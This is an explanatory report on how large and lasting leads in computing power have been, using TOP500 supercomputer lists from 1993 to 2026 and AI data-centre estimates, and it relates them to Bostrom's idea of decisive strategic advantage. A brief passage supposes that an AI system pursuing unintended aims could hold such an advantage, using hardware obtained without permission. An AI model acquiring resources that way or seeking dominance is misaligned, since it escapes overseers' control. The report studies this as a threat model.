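# How large are leads in leading-edge compute, and how long do they last?

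## What is being asked: compute, leads and decisive strategic advantage

Compute is shorthand for computing power and for the work it does. Modern artificial intelligence (AI) needs enormous amounts of compute, and a handful of companies and governments own far more than anyone else. A lead in compute is the gap between whoever has the most and whoever has the second most. The TOP500 project has provided a record of such leads since 1993 by ranking the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year. More recently, researchers have begun to track the largest AI data centres and to estimate how much computation goes into the largest AI models.

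The record of past leads matters outside the computer industry because some writers on AI worry that one company, state or AI system could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it from running the world. How plausible that is depends in part on how far ahead leaders normally get. A runaway winner would be a break with the past if first place usually changes hands every year or two by modest margins, but not if leaders are normally many years ahead.

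### A speed and a quantity

People use "compute" to mean two different things. One is the rate at which a machine calculates, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one piece of arithmetic on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The fastest machine on the November 2026 list from TOP500 (2026) is LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, China. It reached 2.198 exaFLOP/s, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, on Linpack, a standard test in which the machine solves a very large set of linear equations.

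The other is the total number of operations a job takes from start to finish. The job that matters most here is the training run, the computation that produces an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, a New York Times article in Italian translation, puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ additions and multiplications. That total doesn't depend on how fast the work is done, so a slow machine could do the same work given enough time.

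A computer's speed multiplied by its running time gives the total computation it performs. At its Linpack speed, LineShine would complete GPT-4's training computation in about 9.6 million seconds, or roughly 110 days. This is only a rough illustration, because no machine sustains its test speed for months, and Linpack requires high-precision numbers, while AI training can use lower-precision ones that most machines process faster. On a test that mixes the two, TOP500 lists LineShine at 7.92 exaFLOP/s. Data centres built for AI are much faster at training. The largest in the world in December 2025 could have completed more than twenty GPT-4-sized runs in a month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

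The company with the biggest data centre has the highest rate, but a rival with a smaller site can still carry out the largest single training run if the leader splits its capacity between answering customers' questions, running experiments and training several models at once. Owning chips is also different from using them, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separates the two. It adds estimates of how much compute the largest developers use, regardless of who owns it, to the research group's existing estimates of who owns the world's AI chips.

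### Why compute stands in for capability

Capability, meaning what AI systems can do, would be a better measure of dominance than compute, but it is hard to put on a single scale and nearly impossible to compare across decades. Compute is much easier to count. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names data, algorithms and compute as three technical inputs to AI, all of which require skilled people. Data and algorithms are intangible and easy to copy, while compute depends on physical hardware. Large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips, which use a great deal of electricity, and an outsider who knows the type and number of chips can estimate the installation's total computing speed.

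Compute is also expensive, so spending on it is a fair sign of how seriously someone is trying. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes compute as by far the largest expense of AI companies and cites a report that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries.

Compute and capability have grown together. OpenAI's first GPT model, GPT-1, was released in 2018 and took about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. GPT-4 took more than a million times as many. GPT-6 Astra, launched in 2026, took nearly 10²⁷ by Bhatia's figures, over fifty million times as many as GPT-1. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute has grown about fivefold a year across leading language models since 2020, and that more compute, power and data have "consistently led to better performance". IAPS adds that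 the correlation has held for more than a decade, but that no one knows for sure whether it will continue.

This correlation is mostly a correlation over time, and as compute grew, so did budgets, datasets and the number of good researchers, while algorithms improved. Compute very reliably distinguishes the models of 2018 from those of 2026, which differ by a factor of fifty million. It is a less reliable guide to leads, which are comparisons between two actors at the same date, when the difference may be a factor of two or less. For example, GPT-5 came out after GPT-4.5 but took less compute to train, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains, probably because OpenAI thought market pressure left too little time for a larger run. That comparison covers only each model's final training run, and with experiments included GPT-5 probably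 took more compute in all.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry about a runaway winner its standard name, "decisive strategic advantage", in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has this advantage when its "level of technological and other advantages" is high enough to achieve "complete world domination".

The standard for a decisive strategic advantage is high, and it changes with what everyone else has. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that a technology good enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also observes that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, or threatening to, because a ruler may have to be safe from every present and future attack. Two nuclear powers can each annihilate the other without either having a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence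 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group summary of the chapter, separates the question of whether a project will get a decisive advantage from the question of whether it will then use that advantage to become the world's single decision-maker, which Bostrom calls a singleton.

Bostrom compares how far the second project trails the first with how long the takeoff lasts, which is the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to overwhelming power. If the gap is longer than the takeoff, the first project finishes its takeoff before the second starts. If the gap is much shorter, several projects go through the takeoff at the same time, and probably none of them will be able to dominate the rest.

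The holder of a decisive strategic advantage could be a company that builds the decisive system and keeps control of it, a state, or an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Much of the policy debate assumes that it would be a state. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* identifies this premise in the case for an American race against China, which assumes that some possible AI technology would give one of today's superpowers a decisive strategic advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine a similar assumption, that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would bring a decisive military advantage, and argue that anyone who believes it should regard the race itself as extremely dangerous.

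Which compute to count depends on which of these holders one means. For a company, it is the chips the company owns or rents. For a state, it is arguably everything on its territory that it could requisition. For an AI system, it is whatever hardware the system can get itself run on, with or without permission. Depending on the kind of actor one means, the same list can put either China or the United States ahead. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that China has the fastest machine on the November 2026 list but only 18 of the 500 systems, against 163 for the United States.

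### What ordinary leads would imply

Nobody knows when AI will reach the point at which a lead could become decisive. The sensible starting assumption is that the leader at that point will be about as far ahead as leaders usually are, so the history of past leads is useful for estimating the size of that lead.

If leads in compute are usually small and short, the leader will probably have a close rival at the critical moment, whenever it comes, and one actor will pull away only if something unusual happens. A discovery could let the leader get far more out of each chip, an embargo could cut rivals off from new hardware, a government could merge its companies' data centres into a single project, or an AI system could become good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement. Anyone who forecasts that one actor will dominate would then have to identify the cause they expect and give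 reasons to expect it.

If leads are usually large and long, whoever is in front at the critical moment would already be years ahead in compute, without any special cause. Anyone who expects the others to catch up would then have to explain why.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended the first picture in a dissenting note to KatjaGrace's summary. He observed that new technologies normally spread through the whole world before a small group can do much with them alone, so anyone who argues that AI will give a decisive advantage has to argue that AI is an unusual technology. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a project with a hundred billion dollars would need only a 100-fold jump, which is still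 very large but no longer absurd.

AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* paraphrases a similar view that its author had often heard. On that view, sudden jumps in technology are very rare, so AI should develop like the Industrial Revolution, with growth spread over many projects that trade with and steal from one another. Other projects would always be "only slightly less powerful" than the leader, and coalitions would form against it. The essay's title indicates disagreement with the conclusion. The claim about rivals' power can be checked against the lists, at least for compute.

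Any such check has to measure the size and duration of a lead separately, because a large lead can disappear within six months and a small one can last for years. Bostrom compares two lengths of time, so if first place has twice the compute of second place, that ratio has to be converted into months or years. At Epoch AI's figure of fivefold annual growth in training compute, a twofold lead would be about five months.

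### The two links

Even a large and durable lead in compute is some way short of a decisive strategic advantage. Two further things have to be true.

The first link is from a compute lead to a capability lead. The actor with more compute has to end up with better AI than its rivals, by a margin that reflects the extra compute. This may not happen if the rivals have better algorithms or can copy its results, or if it uses its chips for something other than building stronger systems. IAPS mentions DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that matched GPT-4's performance at about a tenth of the training cost because of more efficient algorithms and better chips. The essay's reply is that developers with more compute can use efficient algorithms too, and will train larger models with them. The link therefore depends on whether efficiency gains narrow the capability gap between developers with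 more and less compute, or improve both developers' AI without changing the gap.

The second link runs from a capability lead to dominance. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, much thinking about AI policy assumes that an actor whose AI is "sufficiently more advanced" could disempower any opponent. The lead is sufficient only if the better AI yields weapons, wealth, influence or some other form of power before rivals catch up, join forces or attack. A single actor also has to control the AI. KatjaGrace describes a world in which all the copies of an AI together achieve far more than the rest of humanity, yet nobody has a decisive advantage because different people and firms control different copies. She calls this the usual outcome for new technologies.

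Both links have to hold, so confidence in the conclusion should be lower than confidence in either link. If a compute lead has a 50% chance of producing a capability lead, and that capability lead would then have a 50% chance of bringing dominance, the chance of dominance by this route is 25%.

A developer could also take the lead in capability without leading in compute, if it had an exceptionally good algorithm and an ordinary stock of chips. No one could have foreseen this from a ranking of supercomputers or data centres.

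## How to measure the size and length of a lead

Measuring a lead in compute first requires deciding who the competitors are and which quantity to compare. Either decision can change who is ahead.

### Choosing the competitors

A lead can be held by a machine, an owner, a user or a country. When the supercomputer Jaguar replaced Roadrunner at the top of the TOP500 in November 2009, the lead passed to a new machine but stayed with the United States, because both machines were in US Department of Energy laboratories.

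One company often owns an AI data centre while another uses it. According to Epoch AI, the largest site in the world in late March 2026 was owned by Amazon and used by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. An AI lab also can't necessarily use everything its parent company owns. Google rents out much of its compute or uses it for other products, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains, so its lab, Google DeepMind, has only part of it.

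Leads between countries are even harder to measure, because chips in one country may belong to a company from a second and serve customers in a third. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) group supercomputers by location, but warn that location does not show who owns them or who has access.

Whether to rank users, owners or countries depends on the claim. The owner can refuse to renew the contract, but the user decides what the chips compute today, so a ranking of users is the right one for claims about next year's best model. A ranking of countries is probably right for claims about a war or a national emergency, when states might requisition chips.

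### Choosing the quantity

The speed of a single machine is the easiest quantity to look up, but it depends on the kind of arithmetic. In June 2026 LineShine was 1.2 times as fast on Linpack as El Capitan, the American machine it displaced, but El Capitan was 2.1 times as fast as LineShine on the mixed-precision test, by the figures in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). Experts told Reuters that LineShine's first place does not mean China has the fastest computer for AI (carried in The Express Tribune, 2026). Pilz and colleagues report that Microsoft's Eagle is about 1.3 times as fast as Japan's Fugaku on Linpack but nearly 7 times as fast in the 8-bit arithmetic common in AI, because Fugaku has no chips built for low-precision work.

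A second way to measure a lead is to compare actors' total stocks of chips. Chips differ in speed, so researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed. Google's TPUv7 chip can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In practice, chips run below their peak speed. Pilz and colleagues assume that training runs achieve 40% of it on average.

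One can also compare single training runs by their total FLOP. However, a record run uses only part of that year's compute. Kumar and Manning (2025) calculate in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that each year's largest run has mostly used between 10% and 50% of all the training compute recorded in Epoch AI's database of notable models. A record run also does not need the largest machine. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned AI supercomputers were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required.

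The stock is probably the most informative of these quantities for a contest over dominance, because it limits both how large a model its user can train and how many copies of that model can run at once. It also has the poorest historical record, so supercomputer speeds still matter.

### Lead ratio, time in first place and catch-up time

With competitors and quantity settled, there are three things to calculate.

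The *lead ratio* is first place's compute divided by second place's on the same date, so a ratio of 1 means a tie.

*Time in first place* is the calendar time from the day an actor takes the top position to the day another passes it.

*Catch-up time* is how long a rival takes to reach a level that the leader reached earlier. Economists have used a similar measure to compare countries. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) measures how many years before a given year the United States last used a technology as intensively as another country did in that year. Uruguay's electricity production per person in 1990 matched the American figure for 1949, a lag of 41 years. Where no American figure matched exactly, the paper interpolates between the two nearest. The method needs a long record only for the leader, and because every lag is in years, one can compare a lag in tractors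 with a lag in computers. It fails where the supposed leader never reached the follower's level.

A catch-up time is known only once the rival has caught up. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares AI models that anyone can download with models that their developers keep closed, measures the time from when the first closed model passes a given test score to when the first open model does. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. The analysis assigns that gap to January, when it ended. If it assigned gaps to the month they began, the most recent months would include only short gaps, and closed models would always seem to be losing their lead.

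The three measures can conflict. For example, two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, have their compute recorded once a year, and Alder has just taken the lead in year 1.

| Year | Alder | Birch | First place | Lead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | Alder | 1.11 |
| 2 | 110 | 100 | Alder | 1.10 |
| 3 | 120 | 110 | Alder | 1.09 |
| 4 | 130 | 390 | Birch | 3.00 |
| 5 | 420 | 400 | Alder | 1.05 |

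Whether Alder's lead in years 1 to 3 was greater than Birch's in year 4 depends on the measure. Birch's lead was much greater by lead ratio, since it had three times its rival's compute, compared with 1.1 times for Alder. Alder's was greater by time in first place, which was three years for Alder and one for Birch. The two leads were equal by catch-up time, because Birch reached Alder's 100 and 110 a year after Alder did, and Alder passed Birch's 390 a year after Birch reached it.

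Alder's lead was small but lasted because neither company was growing much. Birch had a huge lead, but it was brief because Alder had a large order of its own on the way. In year 4, someone who reported only the ratio would have thought Alder could not catch up.

### Turning a ratio into time

Catch-up time is already in months or years, the units that Bostrom's comparison needs, but no one can measure it for a current lead until the follower catches up. One can estimate the time-equivalent lead today.

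Suppose that everyone's compute multiplies by *g* each year, and that the leader has *R* times as much as the runner-up. After *T* years the runner-up has *g*ᵀ times what it has now. It reaches the leader's present level when *g*ᵀ = *R*, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

*T* = ln(*R*) / ln(*g*).

The leader has grown by the same factor in the meantime, so the runner-up is still *T* years behind. Under smooth growth, the time-equivalent lead equals the catch-up time.

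A lead ratio of 1.5 corresponds to very different lengths of time at different growth rates. The rates below are roughly those of the fastest TOP500 machine in two periods and Epoch AI's estimate for the largest AI data centre.

| Annual growth | Where growth has been about this fast | What a lead ratio of 1.5 is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | Fastest TOP500 machine since 2013 | 14.5 months |
| 1.9× | Fastest TOP500 machine, 1993 to 2013 | 7.6 months |
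| 3.3× | Largest AI data centre since August 2024 | 4.1 months |

The faster compute grows across a field, the less time a given ratio represents. In today's AI industry, a company with 50% more compute than its nearest rival may be only four months ahead.

The weak point of this conversion is the estimate of *g*. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the same conversion for sudden jumps in technology, measured in years of progress at the previous rate. In its example, a quantity that has been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. At the previous rate that would have taken a hundred years, so the jump counts as 95 years of progress. To set the previous rate, the researchers judged by eye whether a trend was straight or exponential and when a faster one had begun, and a different judgement would have changed the answer. For data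 centres, Epoch AI's simulations put annual growth between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold, so a ratio of 1.5 equals a lead of six months at the slowest rate and three months at the fastest.

Lumpy growth is another problem for the formula. The leading level in the Alder and Birch series rose from 100 to 420 in four years, or 1.43-fold a year. At that rate, the formula converts Alder's early lead of 1.1 to about three months and Birch's lead of 3 to about three years, but catching up took one year in both cases. The formula is reasonable for an average over many dates, but it can be badly wrong for a single date just after somebody has switched on a very large machine.

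### Few leaders and rough dates

Only a couple of dozen machines have led the TOP500 in 33 years, and the record for AI data centres is much shorter. With so few cases, some ordinary statistical problems become serious.

The TOP500 list comes out twice a year, so the start and end of a lead are each uncertain by up to about six months. A machine that tops exactly one list may have been the world's fastest for a few days or for nearly a year, and one that gained and lost the lead between lists never appears at the top. This uncertainty matters little for a three-year lead, but it can be larger than a six-month lead.

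The current leader, LineShine, took first place in June 2026 and still held it on the November TOP500 list, so its tenure is at least five months, but its final length is unknown. Treating five months as the final figure makes tenures look too short. Leaving out unfinished tenures generally does the same, because long tenures are the most likely to be unfinished when counted. The median often avoids this problem. If four leaders lasted 1, 1, 2 and 3 years and a fifth has lasted 2.5 years so far, the median of the five is 2 years however long the fifth lasts. Dropping the fifth would lower the median to 1.5 years.

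A subtler problem is length bias, which arises because a date picked at random is more likely to fall in a long tenure than in a short one. If a decade has five leaders, four of whom last one year and one of whom lasts six, the average tenure is two years. But a random date has a 60% chance of falling in the six-year tenure, so the average tenure as seen from a random date is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4 years. The two-year figure describes the typical leader, but a forecast about decisive strategic advantage should use the four-year figure, because it concerns whoever leads when something important occurs, and nobody knows that date in advance. On average, half of that tenure, or two years in this example, would still lie ahead. Lead ratios should likewise be averaged over dates, not over leaders.

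Upgrades make a long time in first place hard to interpret. IBM's BlueGene/L led seven TOP500 lists in a row from November 2004, but its owner upgraded it three times, and the first upgrade nearly doubled its speed. Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel lost first place in June 1994 and regained it after expanding from 140 processors to 167. AI data centres are routinely built in stages. A long time in first place may therefore mean that rivals took years to match the original machine, or that they kept matching it while its owner kept adding to it. Catch-up time distinguishes the two cases because it measures how long a rival took to reach the machine's original speed.

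Estimation error can also make the lead appear to change hands when it hasn't. Supercomputer owners measure their machines' speed directly, but figures for AI data centres and chip stocks are mostly estimates. Epoch AI gives its estimates for record-holding sites an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.3 of the truth. If one site has 10% more compute than another, estimates with that margin will put the two in the wrong order 37% of the time, assuming the errors are independent and log-normal. If each update also brings new, independent errors, first place will appear to change hands at nearly half of the updates, even though the true leader stays the same. The order would be wrong about 8% of the time if the larger site had 1.5 times as much compute as the other, and less than 1% of the time if it had twice as much.

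Error also inflates lead ratios. The site with the higher estimate is ranked first, so the measured ratio can never fall below 1. Under the same assumptions, two sites of equal size would show a lead of 1.2 or more about half the time. At 3.3-fold annual growth, dating one company's chips three months later than another's distorts the ratio as much as miscounting them by a third would.

For example, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% more compute than Google DeepMind in December 2025. Google DeepMind's 90% interval contains all of OpenAI's, so each company is about as likely as the other to have used more compute. Overlapping intervals do not always make a ranking this uncertain. Two companies' totals may both depend on an estimate of how many chips Nvidia has sold, and an error in that estimate moves both totals in the same direction. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that the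 order of the two can then be fairly certain even though neither total is.

### Machines that nobody lists

Statistical methods cannot correct for competitors missing from a list, and entry to the TOP500 is voluntary. Pilz and colleagues explain that cloud companies have little reason to take part, since a Linpack run ties up machines and engineers that could be earning money, and that Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny and American sanctions. LineShine, which TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes as "a previously unlisted system", then entered the list in first place. Before that, nobody could have told from the list that El Capitan was about to lose its lead, or whether it had already lost it.

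Machines missing from a list can make the measured lead too large or too small, and the direction of the error is unknown without some information about them. Suppose the two fastest listed machines have speeds of 100 and 50, a lead ratio of 2. If an unlisted machine has a speed of 90, the true ratio is only about 1.1. If it has a speed of 400, the true ratio is 4 and the unlisted machine is in the lead.

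Datasets that researchers compile themselves have different gaps. Epoch AI's data centre records covered about 26% of the world's AI compute in March 2026. Its list of record holders is probably much more complete than that, because the group looked for the biggest sites first. However, it concentrated on the United States and may have missed a large site elsewhere. Totals by company are less reliable. The supercomputer dataset of Pilz and colleagues includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and adding a single system can shift the shares noticeably. Epoch AI's ownership estimates for China leave out smuggled chips. Recent entries are the least reliable. Kumar and Manning fitted their model without the data for 2024 because new AI models reach the database months after release.

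### A checklist for "ahead in compute"

- **Competitor.** Is the claim about machines, owners, users or countries, and are both sides of the comparison of the same kind?
- **Quantity.** Is it one machine's speed, a total stock or a single training run? If it is a speed, at what numerical precision?
- **Date.** Are the chips running now, or has someone only bought or announced them?
- **Size.** What is the lead ratio, and how many months is it worth at the field's current growth rate?
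- **Duration.** How long has the leader been in front, and how long did rivals take to match earlier records?
- **Error.** Did someone measure the figures or estimate them? With estimates as rough as those for data centres, a ratio below about 1.5 is weak evidence of who is first.
- **Absentees.** Who could have a bigger machine and a reason not to report it?

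## Fastest supercomputers, 1993 to 2026: gaps and time in first place

The TOP500 ranking of supercomputers is the longest consistent record of leads in computing power. Its editors have published 68 lists, one every June and November since June 1993, and each gives the speeds of the first and second machines. The fastest machine has typically been a little under twice as fast as the second and has kept first place for about a year and a half.

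### What the TOP500 measures

To enter the list, a machine's owner runs Linpack, a benchmark that solves *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns. This takes about ⅔*n*³ operations, and dividing that number by the running time gives the machine's speed, called Rmax. According to the 2002 list reproduced by Parallel.ru, Japan's Earth Simulator solved a system of 1,075,200 equations. That takes about 8.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, so at its Rmax of 35.86 teraflop/s (trillion operations per second) the run took nearly six and a half hours.

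In *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, the list's editors (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) write that they wanted measured speeds because the estimates in circulation were often "outlandish". They chose Linpack because it had far more published results in the early 1990s than any other test. The main alternative would have let them rank no more than 40% of the machines.

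Linpack mostly tests how fast processors do arithmetic, and slow memory hardly affects the result. It has tracked the speed of real scientific programs quite well, although the editors never meant it to represent them. The editors compared the fastest machine each year with the winner of the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for scientific applications on supercomputers. The winning programs ran at about half the leader's Linpack speed on average, and the two series grew at almost the same rate, 1.85-fold and 1.89-fold a year. A Linpack lead was therefore a reasonable sign of a lead in traditional scientific computing, at least up to 2014.

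TOP500 also publishes results for two newer tests. HPCG depends heavily on moving data in and out of memory, and HPL-MxP mixes high-precision and low-precision arithmetic. The choice of test can change the size and length of a lead. Fugaku, a Japanese machine, lost first place on Linpack in June 2022 but kept it on HPCG until June 2025, when it fell to second. In November 2025, the American machine El Capitan was 4.1 times as fast as Fugaku on Linpack but only 1.09 times as fast on HPCG, by TOP500's figures.

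### Every leader since 1993

The table below lists every machine that has ranked first on the TOP500 list. Speed is the machine's Rmax on the first list it led, and the lead ratio compares that speed with the second-place machine's on the same list. Speeds rise from gigaflop/s (10⁹ operations per second) through teraflop/s (10¹²) and petaflop/s (10¹⁵) to exaflop/s (10¹⁸).

| Machine | Country | Lists in first place | Number of lists | Speed on entry | Lead ratio on entry |
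|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM-5 | US | June 1993 | 1 | 59.7 gigaflop/s | 2.0 |
| Numerical Wind Tunnel | Japan | Nov 1993 | 1 | 124 gigaflop/s | 2.1 |
| Paragon XP/S 140 | US | June 1994 | 1 | 143 gigaflop/s | 1.2 |
| Numerical Wind Tunnel (expanded) | Japan | Nov 1994 to Nov 1995 | 3 | 170 gigaflop/s | 1.2 |
| SR2201 | Japan | June 1996 | 1 | 232 gigaflop/s | 1.4 |
| CP-PACS | Japan | Nov 1996 | 1 | 368 gigaflop/s | 1.6 |
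| ASCI Red | US | June 1997 to June 2000 | 7 | 1.07 teraflop/s | 2.9 |
| ASCI White | US | Nov 2000 to Nov 2001 | 3 | 4.94 teraflop/s | 2.1 |
| Earth Simulator | Japan | June 2002 to June 2004 | 5 | 35.9 teraflop/s | 5.0 |
| BlueGene/L | US | Nov 2004 to Nov 2007 | 7 | 70.7 teraflop/s | 1.4 |
| Roadrunner | US | June 2008 to June 2009 | 3 | 1.03 petaflop/s | 2.1 |
| Jaguar | US | Nov 2009 to June 2010 | 2 | 1.76 petaflop/s | 1.7 |
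| Tianhe-1A | China | Nov 2010 | 1 | 2.57 petaflop/s | 1.5 |
| K computer | Japan | June to Nov 2011 | 2 | 8.16 petaflop/s | 3.2 |
| Sequoia | US | June 2012 | 1 | 16.3 petaflop/s | 1.6 |
| Titan | US | Nov 2012 | 1 | 17.6 petaflop/s | 1.1 |
| Tianhe-2 | China | June 2013 to Nov 2015 | 6 | 33.9 petaflop/s | 1.9 |
| Sunway TaihuLight | China | June 2016 to Nov 2017 | 4 | 93.0 petaflop/s | 2.7 |
| Summit | US | June 2018 to Nov 2019 | 4 | 122 petaflop/s | 1.3 |
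| Fugaku | Japan | June 2020 to Nov 2021 | 4 | 416 petaflop/s | 2.8 |
| Frontier | US | June 2022 to June 2024 | 5 | 1.10 exaflop/s | 2.5 |
| El Capitan | US | Nov 2024 to Nov 2025 | 3 | 1.74 exaflop/s | 1.3 |
| LineShine | China | June 2026 onwards | 2 so far | 2.20 exaflop/s | 1.2 |

LineShine still leads, so its tenure is excluded here. The other 22 tenures lasted a mean of 3.0 lists and a median of 3, or about a year and a half. The median will stay at 3 however long LineShine leads. Eight tenures lasted only one list. The longest, those of ASCI Red and BlueGene/L, lasted seven lists, and no machine has led for four years.

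The machine in first place on a random date held that position for an average of 4.3 lists in total, or about 2.2 years. The machine in first place on a given list was still there a year later 45% of the time, two years later 16% of the time, and three years later 3% of the time.

Countries keep the lead for longer than machines do. Of the 22 changes of leader, only 14 moved first place to another country. That gives 14 completed tenures by country, with a mean of 4.7 lists (about 2.4 years) and a median of 4 (two years). The United States had the longest, leading twelve lists in a row with BlueGene/L, Roadrunner and then Jaguar. China led ten in a row with Tianhe-2 and TaihuLight. For a date chosen at random, the leading country's tenure lasts 3.8 years on average from start to finish, and on 26% of dates the leading country kept first place for at least three more years.

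In all, the United States has led 38 lists, Japan 17 and China 13. Every American system that ranked first was in a Department of Energy laboratory, so a single owner held first place whenever the United States did.

Published studies of the Top500 lists mostly cover growth or how long machines stay listed, not how long they lead. The nearest comparison is in Feitelson's *On the Interpretation of Top500 Data*, which found that a machine's rank number doubled every year in the early lists. At that rate, a leader would be second after one year and fourth after two. This roughly fits the period before 2013, when the median time in first place was nine months. Machines now slip down the list much more slowly. TaihuLight led in June 2016 and was still 27th a decade later, so its rank number doubled about every two years. Yearly doubling would have put it past 1,000th place.

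### How far ahead the leader is

The median lead ratio across all 68 lists is 1.9. The lead was narrowest in November 2008 and June 2009, when Roadrunner was 4% faster than Jaguar, and widest when the Earth Simulator was almost 5 times as fast as the second-place machine.

| Lead ratio | Lists | Share of lists |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.25 | 12 | 18% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 10 | 15% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 17 | 25% |
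| 2 to 3 | 23 | 34% |
| Above 3 | 6 | 9% |

The leader was more than twice as fast as the runner-up on 43% of lists, but rarely more than three times as fast. These figures have almost none of the estimation error that affects figures for data centres, but they can be misread as gaps between rival designs. On the first list, both of the top machines were CM-5s, and the leader was twice as fast mainly because it had 1,024 processors, while the other, a machine in Minnesota listed as *CM-5/544*, had 544.

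Comparing countries can also give a very different ratio from comparing machines. In November 2024 El Capitan was only 1.3 times as fast as the second-fastest machine, Frontier, but both were American. El Capitan was 3.6 times as fast as Italy's HPC6, the fastest listed machine outside the United States.

#### The Earth Simulator, June 2002

The Earth Simulator entered the list at 35.86 teraflop/s, about five times the 7.23 teraflop/s of the previous leader, ASCI White. Japan built it to run global climate models, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004*, and gave it vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at a time. Its theoretical peak was 3.3 times ASCI White's. It reached 88% of its peak on Linpack, compared with 59% for ASCI White, and this higher efficiency accounts for the remaining factor of 1.5.

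*TOP500 Supercomputers for June 2002* (2002) called the machine "as expected the clear new number 1", but American laboratories still needed more than two years to pass it. The ratio of first place to second was 4.6 on the November 2002 list, but that figure is too high, because TOP500's *November 2002* (2002) lists the two halves of the American machine ASCI Q separately, in second and third place. In June 2003 TOP500 listed ASCI Q as one entry of 13.88 teraflop/s, and the ratio was 2.6. In June 2004 it was 1.8, with another American machine, Thunder, in second place.

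A prototype of the machine that ended the lead, IBM's BlueGene/L, was already fourth in June 2004 at 11.68 teraflop/s (TOP500, 2004). Five months later a much larger version reached 70.72 teraflop/s. At the growth rate of the time, about 1.9-fold a year, a ratio of 5.0 corresponded to two and a half years. BlueGene/L took the lead after 2.4 years, so converting the ratio to time gave a good estimate in this case.

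#### Fugaku, June 2020

Fugaku entered the list at 415.5 petaflop/s, 2.8 times as fast as Summit at 148.6. An expansion to 442 petaflop/s in November 2020 raised the ratio to 3.0. Growth in top performance had slowed to about 1.4-fold a year, so that ratio equaled 3.2 years of growth, the largest lead in the list's history measured in time. The Earth Simulator's ratio was far higher, but its lead equaled fewer years of growth because supercomputers were improving faster then.

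This time the conversion overestimated the lead. Frontier passed Fugaku after two years, and at 1.10 exaflop/s it was 2.5 times as fast. The US Department of Energy had signed the contract for Frontier in May 2019, more than a year before Fugaku took first place, and had expected the machine in 2021. If Frontier had arrived on schedule, Fugaku's lead would have been even shorter. Publicly announced US supercomputer orders were therefore a better guide to when Fugaku's lead would end than the ratio was.

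#### LineShine, June 2026

LineShine entered at 2,198 petaflop/s, 1.22 times El Capitan's 1,809. That is the smallest ratio for a new leader since Titan's in 2012, and it equals about seven months of growth at 1.4-fold per year. TOP500 (2026) reports no change in the top ten on the November list and no other large new Chinese system.

LineShine's lead over El Capitan is small but certain. It disappears if owners are compared instead of machines. The US Department of Energy has the second, third and fourth machines on the list, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, which together reach 4,174 petaflop/s, or 1.9 times LineShine's speed. This sum of Linpack scores overstates what the three machines could do on a single problem, but it is a fair measure for many independent jobs.

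### Slower growth, longer leads

The fastest machine's speed grew about 1.9-fold a year from June 1993 (59.7 gigaflop/s) to June 2013 (33.9 petaflop/s), and has grown about 1.4-fold a year since. The slower period began with Tianhe-2 leading six lists in a row at the same speed. ServerWatch's *Supercomputing Power Stagnates as Tianhe-2's Speed Remains Unchallenged* noted two years of zero improvement at the top. In June 2015, TOP500 called the age of the ten leading machines "unprecedented", since eight of them dated from 2011 or 2012. *Green HPC* (2024), an analysis of the whole list, finds a clear break in the second half of 2013.

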